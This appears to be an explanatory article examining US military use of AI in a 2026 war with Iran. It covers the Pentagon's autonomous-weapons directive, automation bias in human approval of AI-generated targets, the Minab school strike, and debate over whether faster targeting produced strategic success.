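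Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, which can be a single target or a particular group, such as one formation of tanks. "Any tank of this model" would be too broad. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* pointed out that if a brigade sends drones after a tank formation and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, the definition leaves unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

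Both kinds of weapon must be designed to let troops exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation. The military must also test these weapons under realistic conditions. A weapon that can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get further input from an operator.

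Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops use them. Weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they do not select people as targets. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

Michael Horowitz, whose office oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. Even officers have misunderstood the policy. In 2021 an Army colonel working on counter-drone systems said that Pentagon policy required a person to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said he was "simply wrong" about this.

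Much of the AI used in this war falls outside the directive, which excludes unarmed vehicles and anything that isn't a weapon system. The table is based on the directive's wording and what is publicly known about each system, and the Pentagon's own classifications may differ.

| System | How the directive seems to apply |
|---|---|
| Claude, the cockpit warning tool, Transcom's apps | Outside it, because they are not weapons |
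| GARC patrol boats, the Corsair that rescued the Apache crew, the Dive-LD | Outside it, because they were unarmed |
| Corsairs carrying explosives | Inside it if they used autonomous functions, but exempt from senior review if a person chose the target |
| LUCAS | Exempt from senior review if a person chose the target |
| Merops | Exempt from senior review if the crew chose the target, and possibly even if the interceptor did, when it was defending a base under supervision |

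The directive therefore did not cover this model of boat when it rescued two pilots in June, but probably did when the same model attacked Bandar Abbas in July.

Just Security wrote that it knew of no report that the US military had authorised a fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, and of no direct Pentagon statement that it had not. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* stated that the Pentagon "is not publicly known" to be using Claude or any comparable model inside such weapons.

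A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued that the new version should treat the software that finds and assigns targets as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then cover Maven, and Claude when it helps with targeting, but not the transport apps.

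Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona feared that the update would instead weaken safeguards. He wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that this would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A critic quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) pointed out that the executive branch can waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress. A Senate committee has approved rules that would become law if passed, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called their passage uncertain in July. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

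### How much scrutiny does a target get?

Cooper said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and Trump told Time magazine in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. Lauren Kahn, who is outside the government, also told NPR that AI was not deciding who lives and who dies. There is no known report of an American strike in Iran that nobody approved.

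Critics worry more about what the human approval consists of. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, who feared that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a hearing on 16 September told Congress that human approval might not be enough to guarantee control.

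The software makes approval very easy. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a Palantir conference in March that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems. With Maven, he said, they could identify a target, choose how to attack it and start the attack "all from one system". Checking a second system takes time, but it can reveal that two databases disagree.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each target could have received more attention than that, because many officers work at the same time and planners had probably prepared much of the list before the war. Giving each target an hour of one officer's time would have required 125 officers working eight hours each, which a large military could manage. The pressure was greater for the roughly 4,000 targets that appeared after aircraft had taken off, since nobody could have checked those strikes in advance.

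The military has not published how long reviewers spent on each target or how many they rejected. A low rejection rate could mean either that the software was accurate or that reviewers approved its suggestions with little scrutiny. The military could test this by planting targets known to be wrong in a training exercise and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Evidence that operators approved AI recommendations carelessly comes mainly from the Israeli army. Scott Bade, a Eurasia Group analyst, told GZERO Media that Israeli operators in Gaza accepted their targeting software's recommendations "pretty uncritically" after tests had satisfied the army that the software's margin of error was acceptable. American staff worked under different rules in the Iran war and may have behaved differently.

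Amaral's concern applies mainly to target-finding software. It applies to LUCAS and the explosive boats only indirectly, when they attack a target that someone approved too quickly. The cockpit warnings raise a different problem, because nobody approves them one by one. Transcom's planners can accept a summary as uncritically as a targeting officer accepts a list, but they usually have time to correct a mistake before anyone is hurt.

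### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cited UN and Iranian officials who counted at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Other reports put the total at about 175. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, later gave a total of 156, including 120 children.

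The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been part of it. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at CENTCOM had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. In a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), people familiar with the targeting also said that an intelligence error was the probable cause.

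Later reports suggest that the military had several chances to catch the mistake. According to a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and left a note, but the note was missed, and the systems involved did not exchange information. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

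An independent investigation began in March, and CENTCOM received its findings in April. An official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved many layers, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon publish the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them by 26 November, O'Connor wrote, so everything known about the investigation comes from leaks and anonymous briefings.

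These accounts disagree about AI's role. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". Klare called AI's role unclear, but in the same article he wrote that, according to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, the school was on a list of targets that AI had produced, and people had not overseen its inclusion closely enough. The New York Times, by contrast, described officers creating the coordinates. O'Connor cited unspecified media reports that had blamed over-reliance on AI, among other things.

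Three researchers at the London think tank RUSI inferred from how widely US forces use AI tools that such tools were "almost certainly involved" in some part of preparing the strike. In RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, they still classed the mistake as human, because people had failed to keep the intelligence up to date. GZERO Media noted that AI gets blamed when things go wrong even if there is no evidence that anyone used it.

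No published finding establishes whether AI selected the school. The full report could settle this by showing how the building got onto the list, whether the software displayed the age of the data, and whether anyone opened the underlying file before approving the strike.

Directive 3000.09 was in force but did not protect the school, because it restricts weapons that might choose their own targets and, according to the New York Times, people had set these coordinates. The same error could have sent a LUCAS drone or an explosive boat to the wrong building.

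### Knowing when to question a machine

Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, an Air Force fellow at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, wrote in the institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* on 2 November that AI made American operations much faster. But she argued that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation, because a bad one can do operational or strategic harm.

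Brennan is mainly concerned with targeting. She counts General Conley's cockpit warnings among the benefits of AI, but her argument also applies to them. She says that Anduril's Lattice integrated sensor data in the war, though she cites no official confirmation. Her advice may soon matter to allies too, since CENTCOM has announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates.

Analysts need information about the underlying data, as well as a sceptical attitude, to know when to question a recommendation. An analyst who sees a building labelled "military, high confidence" has no particular reason to doubt the label unless the screen also shows that the building was last checked in 2013. The Pentagon's AI principles, which it adopted in 2020 and repeated in the 2023 directive, call for data sources that staff can audit. It is not publicly known how well the software used in Iran met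 that standard.

The advice is hardest to follow where AI saves the most time. Cockpit warnings arrive too fast for anyone to question each one, though staff could review a sample afterwards. Transcom's planners have more time to check a summary they doubt.

Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer who now studies military technology, goes further than Brennan. In an article republished by Georgia Tech (2026), he argued that AI makes people more important in war. He says AI improves prediction, which he defines as producing new data from existing data, such as a guess that a shape in a satellite image is a missile launcher. Because software has no values or commitments of its own, people still have to judge what is worth predicting and what to do with the result, and they have to make many more of these judgements when an army can make many more predictions.

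Lindsay also argues that automation bias is not new. He cites Igloo White, a computerised sensor network that Vietnamese decoys often fooled during the Vietnam War, and the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. His argument covers most of the software in this war, since he counts logistics and administration as uses of decision support systems. It applies less well to an interceptor drone in its final seconds, when people have already made all their judgements.

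A greater need for judgement doesn't guarantee that anyone exercises it. If an army uses faster software to strike more targets with the same number of staff, each officer has more targets to judge and less time for each. Prediction can also be hard to separate from judgement. Software that ranks targets by importance relies on someone's earlier judgement of what "important" means, and an officer working down the list may never reconsider it.

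The RUSI researchers were more worried than Lindsay about this loss of time. They warned that AI has sped up targeting but people don't think any faster, so the software may start to drive their decisions. They gave the same warning about logistics, training, translation and cyber operations. The US Defense Logistics Agency alone reports more than 200 uses of AI, and the researchers thought people too easily dismiss these as ordinary office software. Transcom's apps are easy to dismiss in the same way.

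A guest commentary for RUSI suggested moving human judgement to an earlier stage, when people have full information and no time pressure. This would suit Merops and the cockpit warnings, because nobody can deliberate once a drone or missile is close. It would not have been enough in Minab. The school there was hit on the first day, so planners probably had more time to check it than they had for later targets, but they were using old information.

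Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, cares less about whether a person or a machine decides than about "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilians often die because nobody challenges a false assumption, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same error faster. He told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so companies don't supply them. Such a feature could, for example, block a strike until someone has looked at a recent image of the building.

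Lewis was talking about strikes, but the results of the cockpit warnings, Transcom's summaries and Merops need checking just as much. The military has published no error rates from the war for any of them.

### What "objectives met" means

Cooper has said the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to "project power outside its borders" and threaten the region. Brennan cited the claim alongside his remarks on AI, but it is about the whole campaign, not any particular software.

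The claim is also hard to test, because "degrading" has no fixed threshold. In April, the White House listed more than 2,000 command targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets among the 13,000 that US forces had struck. Those numbers don't measure what Iran could still do. The steep fall in Iranian attacks by 10 March is better evidence that Iran's forces had weakened, at least for a time.

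Weaker forces can still block a shipping route. Suppose Iran could launch 100 drones a day before the war and bombing reduced that to ten. By one measure, the campaign is 90 percent successful, but if even one drone a week hits a tanker, many shipowners will stay away.

In late November, O'Connor wrote that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which he called "effectively blockaded". CENTCOM gave a more favourable account in October, saying it had helped more than 3,000 ships through, but ships wouldn't need that help if Iran no longer threatened them. Cooper could be right that Iran lost much of its military power, but wrong if he meant that it could no longer endanger the region.

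### Speed and strategy

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that targeting systems are meant to generate as many valuable targets as possible and are not designed to assess whether striking more targets faster leads to victory. He thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that wars like the one in Iran have surprised them.

In July, Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran had been "mostly exhausted", according to sources cited by Axios. US strikes had resumed that month, but Iran kept attacking, which suggests that destroying the listed targets was not enough to win the war. This is the best evidence for Feldstein's argument that finding more targets cannot solve a political problem, although better intelligence might have helped if some targets were missing from the list because they were hidden or mobile.

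His argument is about target-finding software, but it extends to LUCAS and the explosive boats, which give the military more ways to hit targets. It has little bearing on the cockpit warnings, Merops or the rescue of the Apache crew, because their purpose was to keep people alive, and speed directly helps when a missile is on its way. Transport apps are in between, because getting fuel and ammunition to the Middle East faster keeps a campaign going whether or not it is achieving anything.

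Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems had largely done what their designers intended, but that the people using them may not have been able to keep up. Lindsay had made a broader version of this argument in March, writing that success and failure in war usually depend on the people who use machines.

This reply has some historical support. The United States had overwhelming firepower in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and O'Connor noted that shifting objectives contributed to poor results in all four. He also compared Cooper's shortage of targets with remarks by General Curtis LeMay about Korea and Donald Rumsfeld about Afghanistan. Leaders mistook destruction for progress long before Maven existed, so AI can't be the only reason they do it.

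Still, software can influence strategy. A system that produces hundreds of targets a day gives leaders an impressive number to report and an easy next step to approve, while progress towards a settlement is slow and hard to measure. Feldstein thinks AI could make the old habit worse. He also warned that a flaw in the software's design can cause outsized problems, because the software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. Researchers would need records of how leaders chose their aims, and what the software showed them at the time, to show that either happened in Iran.

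The defence is stronger for tools with narrower jobs. The warnings could have reached every aircrew in time, and Transcom's morning summaries could have been accurate every day, while the strait stayed closed. If Cooper is right that the campaign succeeded, it could also have done so despite poor summaries and late warnings.
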